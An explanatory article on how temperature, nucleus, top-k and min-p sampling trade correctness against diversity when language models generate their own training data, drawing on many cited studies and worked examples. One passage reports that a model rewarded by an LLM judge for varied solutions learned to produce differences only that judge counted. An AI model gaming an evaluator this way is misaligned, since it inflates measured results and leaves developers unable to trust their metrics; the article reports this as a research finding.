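# How sampling settings shape the diversity of training data that language models generate for themselves

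## What happens when a model writes its own training answers?

Self-generated training data is text that a language model produces and developers then use to train the same model or a later version of it. This is attractive because expert-written answers are slow and expensive to collect. A model can produce hundreds of answers to a single question, and in mathematics and programming, software can often check them. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a cycle in which a model gathers or generates data, selects the useful part, updates its parameters and refines its outputs, with automatic evaluation throughout. Under their definition, the cycle must run without continuous human labelling, but it may rely on a separate teacher model, checker or scoring model.

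Someone still has to decide how to sample the answers. That decision affects both how correct and how varied the training set is, and a setting that improves one can hurt the other.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers. Sampling settings change the probabilities. Temperature flattens or sharpens them, and truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw.

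One problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, asks how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting with her pay per minute and a 10% chance of starting with the fraction of an hour she worked. Four samples drawn independently from the prompt alone will all start with her pay per minute about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). This repetition is expected, because independent sampling reproduces the model's probabilities even when they heavily favour one method.

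### The loop on one maths problem

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran the full loop on GSM8K, the babysitting problem included. They started from Meta's LLaMA models, which they had first fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specific dataset) on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. For each problem they then took four steps:

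1. They sampled 100 answers at a temperature of 0.7.
2. They discarded every answer with a wrong final number or a faulty calculation, using Python to redo the arithmetic.
3. They compared the equations in the remaining answers and kept one answer for each distinct list of equations. Where several answers had the same list, they favoured the text that differed most from the others they had kept.
4. They added the kept answers to the human-written ones and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the mixture.

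Five of the answers that survived for Weng's problem contain these calculations:

| Calculation in the kept answer | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| 12 / 60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10 | pay per minute |
| 12 / 60 = 0.2, then 50 × 0.2 = 10 | pay per minute |
| 50 / 60 = 0.8333, then 12 × 0.8333 = 10 | fraction of an hour |
| 12 × 50 / 60 = 10 | everything in one step |
| 12 × (50 / 60) = 10 | fraction of an hour, in one step |

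For the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this training raised accuracy on the GSM8K test problems from 35.9% to 41.7%.

This recipe is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and developers still use it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports using a version with four samples per query to train a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. A second language model graded the reasoning for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and the developers favoured queries on which the remaining samples agreed. They then retrained from the clean pretraining checkpoint. For tasks with no exact check, developers can instead rank the samples with a scorer and keep the top one, which is called best-of-n selection.

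### Why the answers need to be both correct and varied

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training answers, whether or not they are correct. Errors in the data therefore become more likely in the output, which is why the answers are checked. But a check on the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) defines the false positive rate as the percentage of solutions whose reasoning is wrong although the final answer is right. In a mild example from Weng's problem, one of the five kept answers describes 20 cents as her pay "an hour" when it is her pay per minute. It passed because the calculation still gives the right final answer.

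Agreement between samples is an even weaker check. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, failed often on some problems and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A filter that selects for agreement would keep those errors.

The need for variety is less obvious. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model got about 53 of its 100 samples per problem right, but Yuan and colleagues found only about five distinct lists of equations among the correct ones. The 33-billion-parameter model got about 89 right, with fewer than three distinct lists, and training on them left its accuracy almost unchanged (54.5%, against 54.6% before). When it trained on answers pooled from four smaller LLaMA models, its accuracy rose to 56.5%, which suggests that it still had room to improve. The pool was also a bigger dataset, so this result doesn't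 isolate the effect of variety.

A narrow training set also causes problems later. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) argues that sampling answers independently and keeping only the correct ones over-represents the approaches a model already favours. Reinforcement learning often comes next, and it commonly compares the rewards for several of the model's answers to the same prompt. If those answers all follow one approach, they tend to succeed or fail together. When their rewards are identical, the comparison gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the model. Methods that sample many answers and then select or combine them also gain little from near-copies.

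Wrong answers can also be useful training data. Gurung and colleagues had a small Qwen model list several approaches to hard programming problems and write out a solution for each. They then trained a copy of the model on only the solutions that failed. On held-out problems that the original model almost never solved, this copy found a working program within eight tries 5.4% of the time. A copy trained on correct programs from ordinary independent sampling, with 64 samples per problem, did so 1.8% of the time. A failed program can still contain a sensible plan, which may be why training on it helps. The same may not hold for easier problems, where correct examples are easy to obtain.

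More variety is not always better either. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on generated datasets with seven levels of variety and found that error on human-written test data fell as variety rose. However, they conclude overall that moderately varied data helps where labelled examples are scarce, and that highly varied data does harm. In their story-writing task, the more varied datasets also tended to drift further from the human-written stories, so the effects of variety and drift are hard to separate.

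### Base models, aligned models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions. Post-training is the later stages of training that make the model useful as an assistant. An aligned model is one that has been through post-training, and many studies call it an "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" model. The term refers only to the model's training, so an aligned model may still behave badly.

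Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, which makes the stages easy to follow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the reasoning version. Pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Next, preference training used about 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to push the model towards the better kind. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, which rewarded answers that passed an automatic check.

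Self-generated answers can enter this sequence at more than one stage. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses them as examples to imitate, while reinforcement learning generates them throughout training. The choice of model to sample from also matters, because post-training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives.

### Counting successes with pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

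Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of size k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 16 samples are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 73%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

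Pass@k can reveal differences in variety that pass@1 cannot. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 samples, the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. Karouzos and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern on GSM8K. With a single answer, the Olmo 3 base model scored 56% and the finished reasoning model scored 93%, but with 16 samples every version they tested scored between 94% and 97%.

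Pass@k cannot distinguish one correct approach from five, so *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* separately measures the average number of unique correct solutions among k samples. Any such count depends on how it defines two solutions as different.

### Measuring variety in wording, meaning and approach

The simplest measures of diversity are based on wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. Suppose a model answers Weng's problem with "She earned ten dollars yesterday" and then "Weng made $10 for babysitting". All ten words are different, so the distinct-1 score is 1.0, the maximum, though both answers report the same result. If the second answer were "She earned two dollars yesterday" instead, the score would drop to 0.6, even though the answers would contradict each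 other.

The same gap appears in real output. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That second measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine distance compares two lists and is 0 when they point in the same direction and close to 1 when the texts are unrelated. Averaging it over all pairs of answers gives one number for the set.

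The average has a weakness that the Vendi score avoids. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, build a table of the similarity between every pair of n answers, divide it by n and take the eigenvalues λ of the result, which sum to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score measures the effective number of different answers in a set of n, from 1 if all are identical to n if none resemble each other. Sixteen answers score 2 if they split evenly into two wholly unlike groups, but about 1.3 if the split is fifteen to one, because the outlier adds little. Going from eight equal groups to sixteen separate answers raises the average distance only from 0.93 to 1.00, while the Vendi score doubles from 8 to 16.

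Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 such measures capture the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly the items fill them and how far apart the categories lie. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives. Graph Entropy did best overall, and Su and colleagues recommend the Vendi score as the next choice. Each test set held 10,000 items, and the text items were Wikipedia sentences, so the tests were very different from comparing 16 answers to one maths problem. The ranking of individual measures also changed with the embedding model. Still, a small change in average distance may not reflect a real change in diversity.

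None of this shows whether a model has found a different way to solve the problem, which is strategy diversity. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. In one example with three solutions, two use the discriminant of a quadratic and differ only in their algebra, while the third uses another method but has much the same notation as one of them. N-gram distance and embedding distance were both larger between the two discriminant solutions than between the two with similar notation. Small changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

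Structural measures get closer by ignoring the prose. Yuan and colleagues compared lists of equations, and Karouzos and colleagues compared fragments of computer programs' syntax trees, which show how a program's parts fit together. But structure can also mislead. The five answers to Weng's problem count as five distinct lists of equations but contain perhaps two ideas. Yuan and colleagues kept the reordered versions so that a model would learn that the order can change. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) proposes a score that compares solutions step by step, and uses it to choose varied training examples. When Lee and colleagues tested that score and four others, all five could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at telling two from three.

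Lee and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5.2, to group correct solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of 80 solution pairs, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 80%. The number of groups gives a direct measure of diversity. On problems chosen because they allow at least three approaches, 16 correct solutions from a base model with 3 billion parameters contained about 2.3 approaches on average.

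The judge works less well as a training target. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model during training for solutions that a judge placed in different groups. Variety fell by 18% as measured by that judge and by 38% as measured by a second judge not used in training. The model had learned to produce differences that only the first judge counted.

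## How do temperature and nucleus sampling trade correctness for variety?

Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied answers from a model. It also produces more mistakes, because the same temperature applies to every token in the answer, including those where only one choice is right. Nucleus sampling limits these mistakes, but less effectively as the temperature rises.

### Forks and locks

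*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the positions in a program into forks and locks. At a fork, several next tokens are good and lead to different solutions. For example, a function might open with a loop or a recursive call. At a lock, only one token is right. After "if n ==", for instance, the program needs one particular value. Other tokens still have some probability there, and drawing one breaks the program.

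Weng's babysitting problem contains a fork, where the solution can work out either her pay per minute or the fraction of an hour she worked, and a lock, where only 10 can correctly follow "12 × 50 / 60 =".

Suppose that a model assigns these probabilities:

- At a lock, the right token has 0.99 and ten wrong tokens have 0.001 each.
- At a fork, four good tokens have 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

### What temperature does to each

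A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and software turns the logits into probabilities. To apply a temperature T, the software first divides every logit by T. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one again:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Here v is the token in question, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that the probabilities approach equality as T grows without limit, and that at T = 0 the model always produces its most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature above zero.

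| | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Lock: each wrong token | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Fork: four good tokens | 0.53, 0.30, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.18, 0.14 |
| Fork: effective number of choices | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Chance of passing fifty locks in a row | 97% | 61% | 1% |

The effective number of choices at the fork is the exponential of the entropy, the same calculation as in the Vendi score. It rises only from 3.4 to 3.7 between T = 1 and T = 1.5, because the four good tokens already had fairly similar probabilities. The same increase does much more harm at the lock. A higher temperature raises small probabilities by a larger factor than big ones, so each wrong token at the lock becomes about nine times as likely, while the least likely good token at the fork becomes only 1.4 times as likely.

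Raising the temperature harms long answers more because they contain more locks. At T = 1.5, a model would get through ten of these locks 38% of the time and through fifty 1% of the time. Even at T = 1, the chance of getting through two hundred locks is only 13%, compared with 90% at T = 0.7. These figures assume that any wrong token ruins the answer, so a model that corrects some of its mistakes as it goes would do better.

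### Truncation, and when the software applies it

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Its weakness is that k is the same at every position. With k = 4, it keeps all four good tokens at the fork, but also three wrong ones at the lock.

Nucleus sampling adapts to each position by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the result is close to ideal. At the lock, the right token alone exceeds the threshold, so nucleus sampling drops every wrong token. At the fork, the top three tokens reach only 0.90, so it keeps all four.

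At T = 1.5, the right token's probability has fallen to 0.91, so the nucleus must include five wrong tokens to reach 0.95. Rescaling raises the right token's probability to about 0.95, which gives about a 9% chance of passing fifty locks. That is higher than the 1% without truncation but far below the 100% that the same cutoff gave at T = 1. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in *Top-H Decoding*, arguing that a flat distribution can bring very unlikely tokens into the nucleus. One response is min-p sampling, which ties its threshold to the top token's probability.

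A stricter cutoff helps only up to a certain temperature. With p = 0.9, no wrong tokens can be sampled at the lock at T = 1.5, but two can be again at T = 1.6. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, describes the general problem that small differences in probability near the cutoff determine whether nucleus sampling includes or excludes a token.

All of this assumes that temperature comes before truncation. Zhang and colleagues document that order in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which applies temperature, then top-k, then nucleus truncation before drawing a token. Another such program, llama.cpp, truncates first by default. In the example, truncating first at T = 1.5 and p = 0.95 would solve the problem, because it removes all ten wrong tokens from the lock before temperature can raise their probabilities and keeps all four good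 tokens at the fork. Truncating first is also more permissive at low temperatures. At T = 0.5, it would keep the fork's fourth good token, which vLLM's order would drop.

The same temperature and nucleus threshold can produce different samplers, depending on which is applied first. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that truncating before applying temperature, rather than after, changed accuracy by at most 4 points on seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but the order should matter little at those settings and cannot matter at T = 1. The example suggests that larger differences would appear at higher temperatures.

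### Why a single setting has to compromise

In the example, T = 0.7 keeps errors at the locks rare but concentrates probability on the fork's most likely option. T = 1.5 spreads probability more evenly across the fork's options but makes errors at the locks more common. Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulation with one fork followed by three locks. Lower temperatures missed good options at the fork, and higher temperatures caused errors at the locks.

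Zhang and colleagues' test on a real model is harder to interpret. They varied the temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. It could have stayed flat because gains at forks and losses at locks cancelled out. But they also found that truncation usually left close to one token to choose from, even as the temperature rose, so changing the temperature may have had little effect on which tokens were chosen. When they sampled at T = 2 with no truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, although training on the outputs still improved the model.

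Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues looked for locks directly in *Control the Temperature* (2025). They took 100 grade-school maths solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had got right with greedy decoding and found the places where its top choice was a whole number. At each one, they measured how much accuracy fell if the model sampled that token and then continued greedily. In one solution, after "So the cleats cost", the top choice, 20, led to the correct total of $115, while sampling 30 led to $105. Accuracy fell much more at some positions than at others, as the idea of locks predicts.

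However, the risky positions also tended to have high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over several tokens. These are a different kind of lock from the one in the example, where the model is 99% sure. If a model gives 20 and 30 similar probabilities, nucleus sampling would keep both, even though only one of them may be right. The probabilities look the same as those at a fork, so no rule that uses only token probabilities can distinguish a choice between good options from uncertainty about a fact.

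Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict where sampling was risky. Their sampler takes the top token at those positions and samples elsewhere. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against diversity. The new method had a better trade-off on all three maths datasets, scoring 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30, while the best of six existing methods scored 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25. One of the six adjusts the temperature according to entropy, and it did no better than plain truncation. They measured diversity by distinct n-grams, so the extra variety may be mostly in wording.

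### What the sweeps measure

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) includes an unusually complete sweep of sampling settings, with 320 samples for each of 150 problems at every setting. The model had been trained with 275 steps of reinforcement learning. In this study, "coverage" means how much of the range of solutions the samples reach.

| T | Pass@1, no truncation | Pass@64 | Coverage | Pass@1, nucleus p = 0.9 | Pass@64 | Coverage |
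|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.7% | 40.6% | 0.138 | 28.4% | 37.7% | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 26.7% | 43.2% | 0.149 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 0.130 |
| 1.3 | 22.2% | 44.5% | 0.169 | 25.2% | 42.5% | 0.157 |
| 1.6 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 0.184 | 15.4% | 43.8% | 0.158 |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 29.5% | 0.147 | 3.4% | 40.1% | 0.144 |

Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowers pass@1 by 5.5 points and raises both pass@64 and coverage. Above 1.3, pass@1 collapses, and by 2 coverage has fallen too, because so few correct answers remain. Even the best of these settings falls well short of the 0.337 that the same model reached early in training.

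Nucleus sampling moves the results along much the same curve as temperature does. At T = 1.3 with p = 0.9, all three numbers are close to those at T = 1 with no truncation. Troshin and colleagues likewise found that existing sampling rules usually followed the same curve between accuracy and diversity, and that none was clearly best.

The temperature at which accuracy collapses varies between models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9:

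| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.3% | 55.6% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.9% | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 81.4% | 67.3% | 7.7% |

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* reports that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 also lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 38 points in one run and 45 in another.

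Sharper locks would explain such differences. If each wrong token in the example had a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the chance of choosing a correct token at all fifty locks would be 99.5% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5. A model that is very confident at locks can therefore be sampled at a higher temperature before errors become common.

The trade-off also changes near T = 1 on tasks with reference answers. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, tested LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters on translation and summarisation at temperatures from 0 to 2. Diversity generally rose with temperature, while quality held fairly steady up to T = 1 and then fell sharply. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared generated text with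 human-curated data and found the best balance of fidelity and coverage below T = 1 for every model except GPT-oss, which did best at T = 1.

### The best temperature depends on the number of samples

In the sweep without truncation, pass@1 was highest at T = 0.7 and pass@64 at T = 1.3. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) explain this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* by examining each question separately. They tested four models on programming, maths and social-reasoning questions. For each question, they tried at least 16 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2 and usually drew 1,500 answers at each temperature.

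Almost every question had a single best temperature, and the success rate fell as the temperature moved away from it. At T = 0 a model gives the same answer every time, so it solves the question either always or never. If that answer is right, raising the temperature can only lower the success rate. If it is wrong, the model needs some randomness to reach a right answer, so the success rate rises to a peak before it declines. For many easier questions the best temperature was just above zero, because a little randomness was enough to avoid the wrong answer given at T = 0.

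When a model samples many answers to each question, it solves the easy questions at almost any temperature and fails on the hardest ones at every temperature. Temperature therefore matters mainly for the questions in between, which take roughly as many attempts as the sampling budget allows. A larger budget brings harder questions into this group, and their best temperature may be different.

Gurung and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.5 on hard programming problems, with four samples each. They counted how many problems the samples solved and chose T = 1.5 for ordinary independent sampling. But raising the temperature does not always help, even with more samples. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), pass@16 on a set of 500 maths problems was highest at T = 1. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the model solved one more problem at T = 1.2 and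 T = 1.5 than at T = 1, and accuracy collapsed at T = 1.8 and above.

Another option is to divide the samples among several temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 samples per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. The pooled samples solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than the 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 alone, averaged over four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. The pool was about twelve times as large, so Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature from one model on AIME 2025. After they excluded lucky guesses with invalid reasoning, these samples solved no more questions than 1,024 samples had.

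Some of the apparent differences between temperatures could be due to chance. In one example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate at T = 0.7 were 2 in 1,024, another 1,024 samples at that temperature would contain no successes about 14% of the time.

Orly and colleagues found smaller benefits from mixing temperatures. If two hard questions have different best temperatures, splitting the samples between those temperatures gives each question only half of the samples at its best one. Splitting therefore helps only if success is more than twice as likely at the best temperature as at a compromise temperature. The best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some budgets, but it only slightly beat a single temperature chosen for each budget.

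### Errors in the training data

Developers who can check answers automatically can partly make up for lost accuracy by generating more samples. In the sweep without truncation, they would need about 2.6 times as many samples at T = 1.6 as at T = 0.7 to collect the same number of correct answers. If developers don't check the answers, the errors go into the training set.

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, asked GPT-3 for short texts with a given label, such as a film review with positive sentiment, and trained small classifiers on the results. Across eight tasks, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 made the texts more diverse but less likely to match their labels. Even so, classifiers trained on the data generated at 1.3 were more accurate than those trained on the data generated at 0.3.

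They also tried lowering the probability of tokens that were already common in the dataset. This increased diversity but reduced label accuracy more than raising the temperature did, and combining it with a high temperature brought little further benefit. With every label corrected, however, the two methods together improved classifier accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 9.4 points when the errors stayed in. Removing texts that fitted no label did not reliably help. Strong classifiers, mostly trained on real data, made the corrections in place of human reviewers, so the 17.8-point gain depends on more checking than many projects could manage.

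Short texts can gain variety with little loss of correctness because they contain few points where only one token is right. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 greatly increased textual diversity and had only a small effect on whether tweets gave the right location and level of damage. More tweets passed the checks overall at the higher temperature.

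In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026), language models produced deliberately altered versions of engineering models for software testing. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the share of versions that compiled fell to as low as 70%, and up to 14% of the versions added no useful variety because they behaved exactly like the original.

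Raising the temperature can also lower the quality of open-ended answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that raising a small model's temperature to 1.5 lowered answer quality by 0.81 points. Voting over the more varied answers recovered 0.17 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### Where temperature barely matters

Average accuracy often hardly changes between T = 0 and T = 1. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Renze and Guven, who tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference within that range. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions, using four newer open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The share of complete answers changed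 by less than half a percentage point for each model.

Results on competition maths are similar. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 38 at T = 0.5, 40 at T = 0.8 and an average of 39.3 at T = 1. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that greedy decoding, which is commonly recommended for questions about long documents, was the most accurate choice in only 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the longest documents, most differences between temperatures were below 2 points.

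Raising the temperature does not always reduce correctness. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on mechanical engineering tasks. Two Gemma 4 models scored almost the same at T = 0 and T = 1, while ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42%. A smaller gpt-oss model improved at higher temperature when it reasoned before answering.

Temperature sometimes barely affects variety. Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, asked three small models to invent people at temperatures from 0 to 1. Of 889 first names, 68% were John or Jane, and both names dominated at every temperature. Temperatures in this range can only sharpen a model's existing preferences or leave them unchanged. Even a moderate increase beyond 1 may not be enough to change the content. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), raising the temperature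 from 0.8 to 1.2 slightly increased variety in style, tone and named characters or places, but the mix of genres stayed largely the same.

Choosing a name is a fork, since hundreds of names would do. But suppose a model gives John a probability of 0.99 and ten other names 0.001 each. The temperature formula uses only these probabilities, so it treats the choice exactly like the lock in the example. At T = 1.5, the ten other names together would still appear only about 9% of the time, and every real lock with the same probabilities would produce a wrong token just as often.

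## Does min-p sampling do better at high temperature?

Min-p sampling can keep a model's answers coherent at temperatures where nucleus sampling produces nonsense. It is much less clear that min-p improves the best achievable balance of quality and variety, because an ordinary sampler at a lower temperature often does about as well. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) claimed both advantages and was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

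### How the rule works

Min-p keeps a token if its probability is at least a fraction b of the top token's probability, then rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens. With b = 0.1, a top token at 80% sets the cutoff at 8%, and a top token at 20% sets it at 2%. The cutoff is therefore higher when the model is more confident in its top token. Nguyen and colleagues recommend values of b between 0.05 and 0.1.

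If the software applies temperature first, the cutoff also depends on T. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so the ratio between any token v and the top token becomes

p_T(v) / p_T(top) = (p(v) / p(top))^(1/T)

Min-p keeps v if this ratio is at least b. Raising both sides to the power T gives the condition in terms of the model's original probabilities:

p(v) / p(top) ≥ b^T

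With b = 0.1, min-p keeps tokens whose original ratio is at least 0.1 at T = 1, 0.01 at T = 2 and 0.001 at T = 3. Like nucleus sampling, it therefore admits less likely tokens as the temperature rises. But min-p compares each token only with the top one, so it doesn't admit a long tail of unlikely tokens just because their combined probability is large.

In the earlier example of a lock, the right token had a probability of 0.99 and ten wrong tokens had 0.001 each. At T = 2, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps eight of the wrong tokens, while min-p with b = 0.1 removes all ten. At T = 3, the ratio of each wrong token's probability to the right token's rises from its original value of just over 0.001 to just over 0.1, so min-p keeps all ten and the right token's probability drops to 50%. At the fork, min-p keeps all four good tokens at both temperatures.

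If the software truncates before applying temperature, the required ratio is b at every temperature. Truncating with b = 0.01 and then applying T = 2 therefore gives exactly the same sampler as applying T = 2 and then truncating with b = 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the rule with two unfinished texts. One is a story that stops after "The battle that ensued", where many words could follow. The other describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, where the model is almost sure of the next word. These are some of the probabilities, in per cent:

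| Next token | T = 1 | T = 3, no truncation | T = 3, nucleus | T = 3, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle: "was" | 70.3 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| Battle: "lasted" | 9.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Battle: "seemed" | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Rainbow: "light" | 98.3 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Rainbow: "sunlight" | 1.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 19.1 |
| Rainbow: "water" | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | removed |
| Rainbow: "moisture" | 0.05 | 2.7 | 3.0 | removed |

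The figures fit b = 0.1. In the rainbow example, min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight", both correct. At T = 3, "water" has 9.9% of the probability of "light", just below the 10% cutoff.

Min-p leaves many more options in the battle example. The six tokens that Nguyen and colleagues list have a combined probability of 94% at T = 1 but only 54% under min-p at T = 3. The other 46% goes to tokens that together had about 6% at T = 1. Some of these tokens may continue the story in fresh ways and others may be mistakes, but min-p does not distinguish between them.

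### Resistance to breakdown

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They used p = 0.9 for nucleus sampling and b = 0.05 or 0.1 for min-p.

| T | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
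| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

At T = 0.7, the two samplers are about equal. At T = 1.5, min-p scores far higher on GSM8K, although its accuracy is about half what it was at T = 0.7. The GPQA results are less informative, because guessing would score 25%. They show that the model still gave a usable answer at T = 3, but not that it reasoned well.

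Other groups testing their own samplers have also found that min-p stays more accurate than nucleus sampling at high temperature. On GSM8K at T = 2, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that min-p scored 49.4% with Qwen2.5 3B and 60.9% with Phi-3-Mini, while nucleus sampling scored below 10%.

A model's accuracy at high temperature also depends on how strict the sampler's setting is. In the appendix of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, Mistral 7B scored 30.8% on GSM8K at T = 2 using min-p with b = 0.3, compared with 6.2% at the usual settings. Nucleus sampling with stricter settings (p = 0.5 and a top-k limit of 10) did almost as well, scoring 30.4% at the same temperature.

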